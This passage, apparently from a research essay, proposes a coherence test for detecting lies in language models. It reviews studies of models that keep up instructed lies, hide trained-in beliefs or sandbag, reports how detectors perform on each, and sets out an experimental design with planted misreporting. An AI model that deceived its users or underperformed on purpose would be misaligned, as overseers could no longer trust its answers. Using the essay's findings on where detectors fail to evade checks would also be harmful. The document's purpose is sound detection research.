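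A speaker who changes all *k* + 1 claims passes the coherence test but makes more false statements for the tester to check. If each claim independently has a 20% chance of having been settled by experiment, the chance that at least one false claim has been settled rises from 20% with one false claim to about 49% with three.

### What lie detectors have achieved

Some models keep up a lie when asked a related question. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) instructed models to deceive, then asked a follow-up question about each false answer. OpenAI's o1 gave a deceptive reply consistent with the original lie in 263 of 383 cases (69%). GPT-4o did so in 198 of 309 (64%) when the instruction was in the system prompt, and a Gemini model did so in 23 of 544 (4%). If every other reply revealed the lie, a single follow-up question would have exposed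 31% of o1's lies, 36% of GPT-4o's and 96% of Gemini's.

These are older models, and keeping a lie consistent through one follow-up is easier than doing so across 21 pairs of variables in separate conversations. The figures are only hit rates, so to judge the method we would also need to know how often a truthful answer is followed by one that conflicts with it.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute measured both kinds of error. They trained models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of underperforming on maths questions in English. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the median for three detectors on the same base models.

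| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied to the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pattern of answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Training explains only part of the drop. When the researchers used prompts instead of training to produce the gender secret, the first and third detectors still scored near chance, so they seem to be bad at detecting this type of lie however it arises. The second scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline. A fourth detector, a language model that read the suspect's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

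None of the four looks for contradictions among related claims, so we can't infer from their results how well a coherence test would do. The results do show that a method that works on lies a model was told to tell may not work on lies it was trained to tell.

Lie detectors can also react to something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes a control in which the false answer is always the more probable text, so a detector that treats improbable wording as a sign of lying will fail it. A coherence test needs similar controls, because long or unusual prompts can make even honest answers less coherent.

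Research on deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, has borrowed a test from clinical psychology. If people who claim to remember nothing score far below chance on two-option questions, they must know the right answers in order to avoid them. On 40 yes-or-no questions about settled causal claims, random guessing would yield 12 or fewer correct answers less than 1% of the time.

Small language models don't seem to underperform by avoiding correct answers. When told to do badly, those in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) favoured certain answer positions instead. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B answered E or F 58% of the time under such an instruction. Uncertain models may also favour certain positions, so this skew alone doesn't show intent. Checking for below-chance scores also wouldn't help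 detect a lie about one causal claim, since a speaker who misreports 3 answers out of 40 can still get 37 right.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that methods based on outputs alone did not reliably detect models trained to underperform, and that probes did relatively well but could raise false alarms.

### A design that could discriminate

A tester could check whether a coherence test can identify the cause of a conflict by deliberately creating each cause and measuring how often the test identifies the right one.

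| Cause | How to create it |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Raise the temperature |
| Ambiguous question | Leave one variable undefined, such as "interest rate" |
| Unreconciled fragments | Use chains with familiar links whose two ends people rarely discuss together |
| Confabulation | Ask about invented chemicals or illnesses |
| Strategic inconsistency | Instruct one copy of the model to misreport a known claim, and train another copy to do so |

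Experiments should have settled the known claim, and the unmodified model should get it right. The claim should also have at least two variables between its cause and effect, so that a coherent lie requires at least three changes.

The tester then asks about every pair of variables in a fresh context, using three framings. The first is neutral. The second adds an irrelevant note, because such notes increased incoherence in Andrews and Sarkar's study of stock forecasts. The third has high stakes and is the same length as the second. For smoking and cancer, the tester might state that the answers will go into a tobacco company's submission to a regulator.

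This third framing could sensibly use instructions from an authority. In *AgentDecept* (2026), such instructions accounted for the most deceptive cases in most models, but the categories differed in size, so the counts don't show which kind of pressure is most effective. The framing shouldn't include new evidence about smoking. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that add evidence because an honest model might reasonably change its answer.

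With seven variables, ten wordings, three framings and three repeats, each version of the model would answer 1,890 questions. All of them should allow "I don't know". The tester could then work through the explanations in this order:

1. If the answers vary within the neutral framing, the likely causes are noise and confabulation. Asking for the mechanism helps to separate them, because a confabulating model will often give several specific but incompatible mechanisms.
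2. If the answers are steady, the tester asks the model to define the variables. Two different definitions point to ambiguity.
3. If the definitions match, the tester shows the model its answers about the links. A correction points to unreconciled fragments.
4. If the conflict appears or grows only in the high-stakes framing, and the changes all favour the tobacco company, strategic inconsistency is the best explanation.

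A model that misreports the claim in every framing will not show the shift in the last step, so the tester needs tasks that depend on the hidden belief without asking about it. Cooney and colleagues used French sentences whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender, and in 78% of cases one of their base models used the gender it had been trained to assume. For smoking, the tester could ask the model to plan a study of cancer rates and see whether the plan records who smokes. The same tasks show whether training changed the model's belief. If the model no longer uses the true claim anywhere, it is mistaken, and the tester shouldn't count its answer as a planted lie.

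The results should include a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each cause, with separate figures for instructed and trained misreporting. They should also include the unmodified model as a baseline for incoherence without planted misreporting, alongside the usual baselines of shuffled lists and simulated truthful speakers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test flags 35 of 50 planted misreports and 10 of 200 honest claims. Its hit rate is 70%, although with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, and its balanced accuracy is 82.5%.

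A test that catches 70% of misreported claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would be about as good as the best published detectors on instructed lies, but it would still produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. If 100 of 10,000 claims were misreported, the test would flag 70 of them along with 495 honest claims, so only 12% of the flags would be correct. Asking about the flagged claims again in new wordings would remove many false alarms caused by noise, but not those caused by an honest model's persistent incoherence.
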